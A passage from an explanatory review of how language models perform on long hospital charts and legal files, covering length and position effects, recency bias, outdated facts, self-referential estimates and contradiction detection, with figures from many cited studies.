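| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3 | 40.6 |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B | 92.6 | 6.2 |

The best three models lost between about two and four points of accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 96.4% to 93.8%, which means its error rate rose by about 70%, from 3.6% to 6.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 20 points. Llama-Poro-2-70B's accuracy collapsed for a different reason, since the longest records exceeded the input length it supports.

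Saukkoriipi and colleagues caution that the four groups contain different patients and a different mix of questions, so the effect of length may be smaller or larger than the measured decline. Accuracy varied much more between questions than between the groups. Averaged over the models, it was 93.7% on the easiest question and 62.8% on the hardest, which asked about drug treatment before surgery.

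These results are compatible with the larger losses on pregnancy charts. The longest Finnish records were shorter than the average pregnancy chart, and most of the Finnish questions named the fact to look up. The pregnancy questions asked for a decision and left the model to work out which facts the decision depended on. Dou and colleagues also found that scores declined with length on lawsuits, where one checklist covers the whole case.

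### Whether models lose the middle

The best-known claim about position is that models get "lost in the middle", a phrase Liu and colleagues introduced in a study published in 2024. Models had to answer a question from a set of documents. They were most accurate when the relevant document came near the beginning or the end and less accurate when it came in between, which gives a U-shaped curve. The gap reached about 20 points in the models of that time.

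*Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) looked for the same pattern in hospital records. The study used MedAlign, a collection of 275 Stanford patient records with questions and reference answers from clinicians. Basu located each answer in the patient's timeline, divided the timelines into tenths, and compared the accuracy of six model set-ups across the tenths. Each set-up gave 366 answers, for a total of 2,196.

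Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, for facts between 20% and 30% of the way through the timeline, and lowest, at 37.6%, for facts between 70% and 80%. It averaged 43.2% from 30% to 70% of the timeline and 45.2% over the rest, a difference of only two points. Basu treats the 21.9-point gap between the highest and lowest figures as evidence that accuracy drops in the middle, but the low point is well past the middle and the high point isn't at either end.

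Chance could produce a gap of that size. The 95% intervals run from 46.3% to 71.0% for the best tenth and from 23.2% to 52.5% for the worst, which implies a standard error of about seven points for each. If true accuracy were the same throughout, the best of ten such estimates would still exceed the worst by about 21 points on average. This rough calculation treats the tenths as independent and equally precise, but it shows that comparing the best and worst tenths gives only weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

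A position in the record's timeline is also different from a position in the model's input. The records averaged about 78,000 tokens, and the largest models in the study were versions of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window. The others were Vicuna and MPT models from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Much of an average record would not fit in a single input, so some of the errors may have occurred because the input left out the relevant text.

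The scoring also added noise because it relied on exact matches and shared words. In a later experiment, Basu found that word-overlap scoring gave full marks to a reply that said only that lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, was "mentioned". The question was whether the patient took it.

That later experiment also doesn't show lower accuracy for evidence in the middle. Qwen2.5-7B read up to 16,384 tokens of each record. It answered two of 30 questions correctly when the evidence lay in the middle of the timeline and one of 53 when it lay elsewhere. Even when given only the key sentence and the five most recent events, it got 10.8% right, so the experiment can't show much about the effect of position.

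Chroma tested position more directly by moving the hidden sentence among 11 places in the text, and found no notable difference in accuracy. Position did matter in a copying task, where the models had to reproduce up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one different word among them. They placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the start. Position effects therefore depend on the task and the model. The evidence for a position effect in hospital records is weak, and moving important documents to the start or end of the input is not a dependable fix.

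### How attention could lose a fact

The usual explanation for both length and position effects involves attention, the calculation by which a language model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next step. The model gives every token a score for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. With scores s₁ to sₙ, the weight of token i is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

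Attention weights add up to a fixed total, so extra text can dilute the weight on the relevant part. If the relevant token scores 5 and all the others score 0, it gets about 13% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens. Among 31,000, roughly the length of an average pregnancy chart, it gets about 0.5%. Its score would have to rise to about 8.4 to keep the 13% weight.

Distractors do more harm in this calculation than ordinary padding. A second token that also scores 5 gets as much weight as the right one, even in a short text. The 2024 note in the penicillin file could take weight from the clinic letter in this way.

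A passage's position in the text can affect the attention scores it receives. In most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the opening of the text is available at every later step. Some methods of representing word order also weaken the link between distant tokens, which favors text near the end, where the question usually appears. Together, these tendencies would put the middle at a disadvantage.

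Real models make this calculation many times in parallel and over many layers, and training can teach them to give relevant tokens much higher scores, so a good model can overcome dilution. Dilution also can't explain why all 18 models in Chroma's tests did better when the sentences of the surrounding essays were shuffled than when the essays were intact, since the length and the words were the same. Chroma's researchers offer no mechanism for the loss of accuracy.

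Basu tested the Differential Transformer, which modifies attention by computing two sets of weights and subtracting a multiple of one from the other to cancel attention to irrelevant tokens. Small models with this change predicted abnormal laboratory results from coded hospital data. The probability that a model ranked a patient with the abnormality above one without it rose from 0.764 to 0.824 for anaemia and from 0.573 to 0.615 for high potassium, but fell slightly for low sodium and low platelets. The experiment didn't vary the position of the evidence, so it can't confirm that attention causes models to miss evidence in the middle of a record.

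### Long-input scores in late 2026

The strongest models have improved sharply at finding one item among similar ones. In a common test, MRCR, the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, and must reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, in the version with eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to one million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. These are the best results at any level of effort, so scores in everyday use may be lower.

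Earlier 2026 models varied widely in accuracy on the longest inputs. CodingFleet, a vendor of AI coding tools, lists scores of 74.0% for GPT-5.5, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens. All three accept about a million tokens, as does Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The size of a model's context window doesn't predict how well the model uses it.

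The software developer Simon Willison suggested that Astra's scores may mean OpenAI has overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs. That seems right for looking up a named item. Most of the hospital stays and charts described earlier are well under 256,000 tokens, and at those lengths the best model should now lose very little accuracy on such a task.

Scores still fall when the answer depends on many parts of the input. GraphWalks gives a model a long list of links between points in a network. One task is to follow the links outward from a starting point, and another is to list the points that link directly to a given one. According to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on following links at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. Part of that drop comes from the task itself, because a longer input means a larger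 network to search, as Chroma points out. On the simpler task of listing direct links, the same model scored 97.5 at one million tokens, about 18 points higher than it scored on following links at that length.

Neither test uses institutional records, and in both the model is told exactly what to find. To answer a question about a chart, a model often has to work out which facts matter, and the results on the pregnancy charts suggest that small models lose accuracy at this step. Small models still matter because some hospitals want to keep patient data on their own computers, which is the use Saukkoriipi and colleagues have in mind. A hospital can measure the loss for its own model by asking it the same questions twice, once with only the evidence and once with the whole record.

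## Recency bias and outdated facts

Researchers use "recency bias" to mean three different errors. A model may give extra weight to text near the end of its input. It may favor documents with later dates, wherever they appear in the input. Or it may answer from a patient's latest visit, or the latest filing in a lawsuit, and neglect the earlier history.

Most software sorts records by date, so the three errors usually look the same. The 2024 pre-operative note in the penicillin file comes last, has the latest date and belongs to the latest visit, so a model that repeats its allergy line could be making any of the three. Small changes to the file would help to tell them apart. If moving the note to the front changes the answer, position matters. If changing only the note's date changes the answer, the date matters. If neither change has any effect, but copying the 2022 test result into the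 latest visit corrects the answer, the model was probably neglecting the older visits.

A model can also make the opposite error and use a superseded fact even when its context includes the replacement. Telling the model to prefer the newest information may reduce this error, but it makes the model more likely to choose a newer statement when the older one is correct.

### What a correct rule has to track

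The table applies four simple rules to the penicillin file and to two variants of it.

| Rule | The file as it stands | Without the 2024 note | With a new reaction in the 2024 note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the newest document | Allergic (wrong) | Not allergic (right) | Allergic (right) |
| Trust the first document | Allergic (wrong) | Allergic (wrong) | Allergic (right, by luck) |
| Trust the majority | Allergic (wrong) | Tie | Allergic (right) |
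| Trust the newest evidence | Not allergic (right) | Not allergic (right) | Allergic (right) |

Only the last rule works in all three cases, and it needs information that a document's date doesn't supply. For each statement, the reader has to know who made it and on what basis. The copied line from 2024 then adds no evidence to the 2019 observation it repeats. The reader also has to know what period the statement covers, which can differ from the date on the page, and whether another statement replaced it. Old statements still matter for questions about the past. If someone asks why a doctor avoided penicillin in 2020, the answer is the 2019 entry, even though the test later disproved it.

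Real charts have the same problem. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a review of medical studies, describes a 2026 study that followed 88 patients for a year after clinicians removed their penicillin allergy labels. Fifteen (17%) wrongly got the label back, although the hospital had an integrated record system. *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history* cites a higher range for hospital inpatients, 36% to 49% within a year. It also notes that removing a label at one site doesn't remove it at others.

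Sometimes nobody removes the label at all. The same review cites a check of 200 notes on drug challenges, in which a patient takes the suspect drug under supervision. In 13 cases the challenge was negative but the allergy list still contained the drug. Some of those entries may have been right, because a patient can react again after a negative test. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* gives one reason for such mismatches: laboratory results and clinical notes often don't connect to the allergy list, so a new test result doesn't update it.

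### Later dates

Many search systems use a language model as a reranker. A first search finds candidate passages, and the model sorts them by relevance. In a hospital's or law firm's retrieval system, the reranker can determine which passages the main model receives.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether dates alone change how models rank passages. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two standard search tests, then put a false publication date in front of every passage. The passage a model had ranked first was dated 1926, the second 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. The model then ranked the passages again.

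The dates shifted the models' rankings of passages but did not determine them. The average passage moved between 1.8 places (GPT-4o) and 5.3 places (Llama 3 8B), though in one extreme case, with GPT-3.5-turbo, a passage moved 95 places. The top ten passages became between 0.8 and 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the test, compared with 90 years if the whole list had been reversed.

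Even that shift may be partly unrelated to dates. The passages a model originally ranked highest always had the oldest dates, so any reshuffling at the top would bring in newer ones. Adding a line of text to every passage might cause some reshuffling by itself. Another run with the same date on every passage would have measured that effect.

Fang and colleagues also had four of the models choose between pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025. The share of pairs in which a model changed its choice ranged from 9% (Qwen2.5 72B) to 25% (Llama 3 8B), although here too the newer date always went to the passage the model had first rejected. Larger models mostly changed their choices less often. All seven models in the study were released by 2024, and the newest models may behave differently.

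In law, the newest text is often the wrong one, because the applicable version of a statute can depend on when the events happened. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests this with questions on German statutes. A model drafted 697 questions with answers, and legal experts kept the 312 that were sound. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 allowed it, so a model that applies today's text gets the case wrong.

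Of the 312 questions, 197 needed an older version of the law. Prior and colleagues gave them to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, and compared questions set before the end of October 2014 with later ones. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they answered from memory or from a database of dated statutes, the differences were not statistically significant.

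The likely reason is that web searches mostly return current law. Older versions may also be harder to find online. Either way, the problem starts with the text the model receives, and Prior and colleagues describe the evidence for a bias inside the models as mixed.

### The latest visit

A fact stated long ago can still be current. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, showed this by asking Anthropic's Haiku model questions about invented people whose chats and emails contained planted facts. The model got 97.9% right with the full history, and 73.0% when it received only the latest 1,800 tokens or so. With the shorter input, it correctly answered only nine of 42 questions about a person's current preferences. People had stated many of these preferences early on and never changed them, so they had no reason to repeat them in their latest messages. A model that received only the latest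 part of a patient's record could miss an earlier kidney transplant in the same way.

Akinrele and colleagues found the same pattern in hospital histories when they sent only the most recent admissions. In both studies the software left out the older text, so these are failures of coverage.

There is less evidence that models neglect history they have received. The models Xiang and colleagues tested did little better with a full pregnancy chart than with one day of it. They may have neglected the older visits, or they may have had trouble with long inputs in general. A clearer test would use questions for which the latest visit suggests one answer and the earlier history suggests another.

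### When the outdated fact wins

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the opposite error by swapping one sentence. They used 74 questions about facts that a numbered list stated one way and later changed. In one condition, the model received the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, so the model still had four statements to read. They told the model that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

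With the unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. With the outdated statement present, Qwen2.5 7B got 33 right (44.6%) and Qwen3 14B got 65 (87.8%). In all 50 answers that changed from right to wrong, the model gave the outdated value.

Retrieving more text lowered accuracy. In a related test on 100 questions, Qwen2.5 answered 45 correctly with 64 tokens of search results and 32 with 512, although the newest statement was in the results every time.

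These facts were artificial, and the update often contradicted what the models had learned in training. One list first correctly attributed *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais and later attributed it to Thomas Kyd. The models may have picked the old value because it was familiar, regardless of where it appeared in the list. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names or with the order reversed. Updates in a hospital chart seldom contradict what a model learned in training, so the loss there could be smaller.

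Changes in the law put a model's training in conflict with current facts. Prior and colleagues asked 115 questions about amendments that came into force after the models' training data ended. Without any outside text, ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for applying the right version of the law on 13.9% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 5.2%. Web search raised these figures to 16.5% for ChatGPT and 55.7% for Sonnet. A legal department that relies on a model's memory will therefore often get outdated law, usually without a warning, since ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer and Sonnet declined 22 times.

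Sometimes a fact changes and nobody records the change explicitly. Someone who once mentioned living in Seattle may later ask about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland without ever writing "I have moved". *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put 400 such changes into chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about each. GPT-5.4 answered 15.7% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, 55.2%. Both models came out in early 2026, so this weakness is not limited to small or old models.

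The wording of the question made a large difference. On changes like the move to Portland, Gemini was right 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when the question took the old fact for granted. Hospital staff often ask the second kind of question. For example, someone might ask, "Which antibiotic can she have, given her penicillin allergy?" even though the 2022 test disproved the allergy.

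Some of the test's changes are debatable, which may lower the scores. In one, a person who lived in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the person no longer lives there, although the person could be travelling.

### A model that reads its own earlier judgement

Some systems return to the same file repeatedly. A hospital tool might estimate a patient's risk every six hours, write the estimate into the chart, and read it back the next time. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested how this affects the estimates.

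The study used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from one US hospital. Half of the patients later needed a ventilator, and the other half were similar patients who did not. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated the chance that the patient would go on a ventilator within the next day. From the second point on, it made two estimates, one from the patient's data alone and one with its own previous assessment added. The error is the difference between the estimate and what happened. For example, an estimate of 40% has an error of 40 points if the patient doesn't need a ventilator and 60 points if the patient does.

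Across 4,580 of these pairs, the earlier assessment increased the error in 46.2% of cases, reduced it in 30.3%, and left it unchanged in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 points. Zeng and Zhang found almost the same figures when they repeated the study with a different outcome, the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

Part of the harm may come from a general upward shift in the estimates. Estimates made with the earlier assessment were 9.5 points higher on average, and at most half of them were for patients who went on a ventilator within the next day. Raising all the estimates equally would therefore do at least as much harm as good.

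A second experiment shows how such a drift could start. Zeng and Zhang kept the earlier assessment fixed and made the new breathing measurements better or worse by matched amounts. Strongly worse measurements raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while strongly better ones lowered it by only 26. Some of the gap arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but a gap remained for moderate and strong changes after they adjusted for this. A patient who gets worse and then recovers could therefore end up with a higher estimate than before.

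To isolate the effect of the earlier assessment, the researchers kept the patient's data fixed and replaced the previous estimate with a number they chose. Changing that number from 10% to 90% moved the new estimate by 26 points. Some influence is reasonable, since an earlier assessment can hold information that the latest measurements lack. But this number was invented, and the average error was 59 points when it pointed in the wrong direction, compared with 33 when it pointed in the right one.

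These detailed figures come from Qwen3-8B, the most affected of the eight models in the study. The average error rose in all eight, by between 0.4 and 3.6 points. The models ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently better. Qwen3-8B was also poor at the task to begin with. Given one case in which the patient later went on a ventilator and one in which the patient did not, it gave the ventilator case the higher estimate only about 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A stronger model might make a better-founded first estimate and handle it better later.

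### Systems that write into the file they read

If a system reads back only its latest estimate, the effect of a single mistake should fade. In the experiment, an 80-point difference in the earlier estimate led to a 26-point difference in the next one. If the same proportion held each time, the difference would shrink to about nine points and then to three. Each step would still add new mistakes, including any upward drift.

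An institutional record keeps every earlier estimate. Staff also copy estimates into their own notes, where the estimates look like a clinician's opinion. After a week, one wrong estimate could appear in ten documents, and a model that reads all ten might treat them as ten sources. The latest copy would also be among the newest documents in the chart, so a model that favors recent text would give it more weight. In the penicillin file, a person carried the old allergy forward once, but software that drafts a note after every visit could do so every time.

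Limited space makes the problem worse when a system relies on a running summary. Spencer cites a 2026 study by Patel in which such a system answered 68% of questions about updated facts correctly, but only 28% once the conversations were 24 times as long.

Citations alone don't keep outdated facts out of a summary. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) separates a stored statement's source, which never changes, from whether the statement is still current, which can change. A summary that reads "allergic to penicillin (emergency note, 2019)" can cite its source correctly and still be out of date. A reader who follows the link will find the 2019 note and may see nothing wrong.

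The simplest protection is to make each new assessment from the original documents and only then compare it with the previous one. Everything a model wrote needs a label so that the software can leave it out, including passages that staff later paste into their own notes. This also discards useful earlier reasoning, but in Zeng and Zhang's tests, earlier reasoning did more harm than good on average.

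Zeng and Zhang found that telling Qwen3-8B to look at the current evidence first made no significant difference to its error, and warning it that the earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated slightly increased the error. They also tried a filter that kept the effect of the earlier assessment only when the breathing measurements had clearly moved in the same direction. Among the estimates that the earlier assessment changed, 46.9% got worse with the filter, compared with 60.4% without it. But the filter kept only 5.6% of the estimates made with the earlier assessment, and the average error was no lower than with the patient's data alone.

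### Marking facts as superseded

Hospitals already have a version of this remedy. *Penicillin Allergy Assessment and Skin Testing in the Outpatient Setting* advises staff to record the date and result of a negative test in the allergy section, so that the next person who tries to enter the allergy sees them. If staff only deleted the old entry, someone could add it again from an old note.

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that keeps an outdated fact in storage but links it to the fact that replaced it. Later searches can use the link to keep the outdated fact out of answers about the present. Ordinary search lacks this protection, and *MedBeads* (2026) points out that a diagnosis doctors have withdrawn can still closely match a question about it.

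Spencer compared two ways of presenting facts that had changed. When the system listed old and new versions as separate dated records, 72 of 81 answers were correct, compared with 79 when it described the history in ordinary sentences. Spencer thinks the separate records did worse because they put the old values back in front of the model. This fits Poikarayil and colleagues' test, where one outdated sentence did harm. It is probably safer to leave superseded statements out of the input when a question is about the present, and retrieve them when it is about the past.

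Deciding which facts have replaced which is harder. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that does this whenever new information arrives, marking older facts as current, outdated or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the share of correct answers on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did best when a question asked about the old fact or assumed it. When a request depended on the new situation without mentioning the old fact, such as planning a commute after an injury, it was right only 32% to 43% of the time, depending on the type of change. The same team created the prototype and the test, and the test contains everyday chats, so a hospital can't assume the same gain on charts full of copied text.

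Automatic marking can also preserve a mistake. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a memory system in which newer information weakens older information that contradicts it, and the effect grows with the gap in age. In the penicillin file, the copied 2024 line would weaken the 2022 test result. *LatticeMind* (2026) proposes a better rule, which is to compare the strength of the evidence first and use the date only to break a tie. The test result would then outweigh the copied line. But a strong old test should not outweigh a serious reaction that happened after it, so the system must also check whether the later statement reports something new.

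Another approach splits the task into two steps. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) had GPT-4o-mini list every statement that matched the question, with its version number, and then used a line of code to pick the newest. They used the same kind of numbered facts as Poikarayil and colleagues. Average accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.0%, and accuracy on the longest histories rose from 61% to 82%. Most of the gain seems to come from making the list, because accuracy was still 76.0% when the model, rather than the code, picked from it.

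On real changes in chat histories, where the code used dates instead of version numbers, the method got 26 of 45 questions right and the ordinary approach got 29, a difference that could be chance. The method also can't answer questions about the past, because it always picks the newest version. A hospital could still have the model list each statement about penicillin with its date and basis, but change the rule to ignore any line that only repeats an earlier one.

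When a question contains a date, software can filter sources by it. Prior and colleagues extracted the date of the events from each legal question and gave the model only the statutes in force on that day. On single-provision questions about older law, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the fully correct outcome in 81.4% of cases with the better of two such methods, compared with 63.7% when it searched the web and 35.4% from memory. On a sample of questions, accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter. The filter works because every version of a statute has official start and end dates. Clinical notes have no such dates, so somebody would first have to work out how long each statement stayed true.

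Some disagreements can't be settled from the file. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object, and neither date nor authority favored either report, until a later check settled the location. A system that recorded both reports as contested, then stored the result of the check, answered correctly 97.9% of the time afterwards. A system that kept all the raw reports and relied on the model to reconcile them each time was correct 57.1% of the time. If the penicillin file had no clinic letter, only a line reading "patient says allergy was ruled out", the right entry would be "disputed", with a request for a test before the operation.

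## Missed contradictions

A system has to detect a dispute before it can mark a fact as disputed. Two statements contradict each other when they can't both be true of the same subject at the same time, given what their authors meant. In the penicillin file, the 2022 letter and the 2024 note contradict each other because they differ on whether the patient is allergic, and nothing happened in between to change the answer. The rash in the 2019 note doesn't contradict the letter, because a patient can get a rash after a dose without being allergic. Only the conclusion staff drew from the rash conflicts with the test.

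Many other differences in a record are not contradictions. A patient can weigh 82 kilograms in March and 74 in June. One specialist may blame a patient's breathlessness on the heart and another on the lungs, and both notes accurately record what the specialists thought. Wording and rounding also create differences. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two Wikipedia articles about New York's subway. One puts the five-cent fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money and the other at $1.70. The annotators didn't count this as a contradiction, because the first figure may be rounded.

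Missing information is a separate problem from contradiction. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares what patients say with their medical records. The system labels a statement a contradiction if it conflicts with the record, and a gap if the record has nothing on the subject, such as when a patient mentions a drug that isn't listed there.

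Where the two statements lie affects how hard the conflict is to find.

| Location | Example | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| In one document | A letter lists the removal of the right kidney, then describes a scan that shows a normal right kidney | The reader has to remember the first statement when reaching the second |
| Across documents | The 2022 letter and the 2024 note in the penicillin file | Years and hundreds of pages can separate the two, and their wording can differ |
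| Between structured data and free text | A note states that staff stopped an antibiotic on Monday, but the medication table shows a dose on Tuesday | The reader has to translate a sentence into a query on a table |

Some contradictions involve more than two statements. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test for search agents, gives an example with three memos. The first lists Ms. Lee as the teacher of Algebra 101, the second assigns her to Monday at 9 a.m., and the third assigns the course's teacher to Friday at 2 p.m. Any two of these memos are compatible, so a reader finds the conflict only by combining all three.

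### Fifty million pairs

To find out whether a chart contradicts itself, a reader must in principle compare every statement with every other, because this question, unlike one about penicillin, doesn't specify which statements matter. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items, which makes 124,750 pairs for 500 documents and about 50 million for 10,000 statements. Doubling the length of a record roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

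Checking every pair would also produce many false alarms. A model that wrongly reports a conflict in one pair in 10,000 would raise about 5,000 false alarms across 50 million pairs. If the record held 20 real contradictions and the model found them all, only about 0.4% of the conflicts it reported would be real. Checking for conflicts that involve three statements is even harder because there are far more combinations. Each packet in *LongHarness Bench* has 2,500 statements, which form about three million pairs but 2.6 billion groups of three.

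A model can still miss contradictions when the whole file is in its context window. It can compare any two statements, but nothing ensures that it checks every pair, and its answer doesn't show which pairs it checked.

Most systems therefore compare only a small selection of pairs. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) compared each sentence with only the five whose embeddings were most similar. For 10,000 statements, that leaves at most 50,000 pairs, or 0.1% of the total. This method misses a contradiction if the two statements don't resemble each other, as with "tolerated oral amoxicillin" and "allergic to penicillin". *LegalWiz* also discarded bullet points and sentences of fewer than ten words, which would remove most of the allergy list in a hospital chart.

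Another approach is to take one suspicious claim at a time and search for evidence against it. *LongHarness Bench* warns that this can mean rereading the same memos while still missing conflicts that depend on several of them. It recommends reading everything once and sorting the statements into a table or network of relationships. If 10,000 statements fell into 500 subjects with 20 statements each, comparing only within subjects would take 95,000 comparisons. This depends on accurate sorting, because the system would miss a conflict between a statement about "amoxicillin" and one about "penicillin" if it filed them under different subjects.

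### Contradictions written for a test

Most tests use contradictions that researchers planted, so that they know what a model should find. In *CONTRADOC*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) had GPT-4 write sentences that contradicted something in a news article, story or Wikipedia passage. Software put one such sentence into each document, and human annotators checked the result. The dataset has 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without one. All are short, between 100 and 2,200 tokens.

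GPT-4 did best of the four models they tested, but its success depended heavily on how much the question gave away.

| Question to GPT-4 | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Does this document contradict itself, yes or no? | 8.0 |
| Does it contradict itself, and if so, which sentences show it? | 35.6 |
| It contains a contradiction. Which five sentences are most likely to show it? | 70.2 |
| Here is one of the conflicting sentences. Which sentence contradicts it? | 77.2 |

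The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a bare "yes" counts as a success in the first, and the third allows five guesses, which would succeed 16% of the time at random. Even so, the largest gain came from telling GPT-4 that a contradiction existed. Giving it one of the two contradictory sentences left it much less to search for but added only seven points. In documents this short, GPT-4 could often find the conflict but answered "no" unless it was fairly sure. When it answered "yes" and quoted evidence, the evidence was right 92.7% of the time.

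People found the task hard too. In a sample of 150 documents, half of which contained contradictions, human readers located 26.7% of the contradictions and GPT-4 located 34.7%. Document length made little difference to GPT-4, but the longest documents were only a few pages, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform on a hospital chart.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, gave the same documents to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents and quoted the right sentence in 70.3% of those, so it located 53.6% of the contradictions.

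GPT-4o reported a contradiction in 39.9% of the documents that had none, compared with between 5% and 6% for GPT-4 in the original study. The prompts and scoring rules differed, but part of the apparent progress seems to come from GPT-4o answering "yes" more often, whether or not there is a contradiction. Part of the progress is probably real, because when GPT-4o reviewed its own answers, false alarms fell to 14.4% and it still located 49.0% of the contradictions.

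A real record can contain many contradictions, so Tan and colleagues joined the documents in pairs to make 224 longer ones, each with two planted sentences. GPT-4o flagged 87.7% of these documents but never quoted both planted sentences. It quoted two sentences on average, about enough to show one contradiction, so it seems to have reported one conflict and stopped. A clerk who corrected only that conflict would leave the other in the record.

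The researchers then deleted whatever the model had quoted and asked again, repeating this until it found nothing more. GPT-4o now quoted both planted sentences in 35.1% of the documents, but its lists had grown to an average of almost eight sentences. The model then cut each list down to the sentences it judged truly inconsistent, which reduced the average to 2.5 sentences and the success rate to 5.4%. This step removed about a third of the correct sentences. The model saw only the list during this step, and a sentence can look harmless when the one it conflicts with is missing.

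### Conflicts between legal documents

The LegalWiz test covers contradictions both within and across documents. Mantravadi and colleagues generated 50 legal-style documents for a fictional aerospace company and planted contradictions in details such as deadlines, procedures and who had issued a policy. They then compared three ways of judging whether two passages contradict each other: a small model trained to classify sentence pairs, GPT-4o, and a combination that used the more confident answer when the two disagreed. People had labelled 100 pairs from within single documents and 306 from different documents.

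| Method | Precision within (%) | Recall within (%) | Precision across (%) | Recall across (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 37.3 | 81.6 | 16.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 76.3 | 31.9 | 88.2 |
| Combination | 89.5 | 89.5 | 66.1 | 76.5 |

Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that contradictions across documents are much harder to detect than those within a single document, but the precision figures overstate the difference. A calculation from the scores gives 38 real contradictions among the 100 pairs within documents, but only 51 among the 306 pairs across documents. The combination wrongly flagged similar shares of the harmless pairs, about 6% within documents and 8% across them. Its precision fell mainly because real contradictions were rarer across documents, and they would be rarer still in a real record. GPT-4o alone did get worse across documents, where it wrongly flagged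 about 38% of the harmless pairs, compared with 16% within documents.

The test provides little evidence about search, because the pairs came from the detectors' own output, with the known planted conflicts added by hand. The contradictions are also blunter than most real ones, because the instructions for writing them banned words such as "however", "may" and "sometimes", which lawyers use to set out exceptions. Even so, people who read the documents to rate their quality noticed only 43% of the contradictions.

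### Real contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani and colleagues looked for contradictions in Wikipedia that nobody had planted. Their system, CLAIRE, takes one fact, searches for related passages, and uses the results to choose the next search. It can also look up unfamiliar terms and check whether two people with the same name are the same person. It then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the fact is to conflict with something else in the encyclopedia.

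In a random sample of 700 facts, CLAIRE flagged 44 as contradicting another passage. People confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample (99% interval: 1.6% to 5.0%), and the other 21 were false alarms. The true rate of contradictions is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss some.

The team also built a test called WikiCollide from 955 facts, of which 331 conflict with another passage. More than half of the conflicts involve numbers, and many of those are off by one. Others require arithmetic to detect. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's article gave his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34.

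With GPT-4o, CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the test facts correctly, whereas calling every fact consistent would have been right 59.0% of the time. Given one conflicting and one consistent fact, it scored the conflicting one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for a simpler method that used one search and one judgement. The extra searching therefore helped only a little, but the test can't measure its full value because it excludes contradictions that a simple search missed. To find enough conflicts, the researchers first ran such a search on 89,300 facts and kept the 1,880 for which it turned up possible counter-evidence.

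Many of the false alarms came from differences that shouldn't count as contradictions. CLAIRE compared facts from different periods, treated rounded numbers as conflicts, and confused what somebody believed with what was true. All the systems in the study mixed up people or things that shared a name. Hospital charts and court files would give such systems many chances to make the same mistakes.

Even so, in half-hour sessions, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. The researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the gain could be smaller on an ordinary page.

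### Hospital notes against structured data

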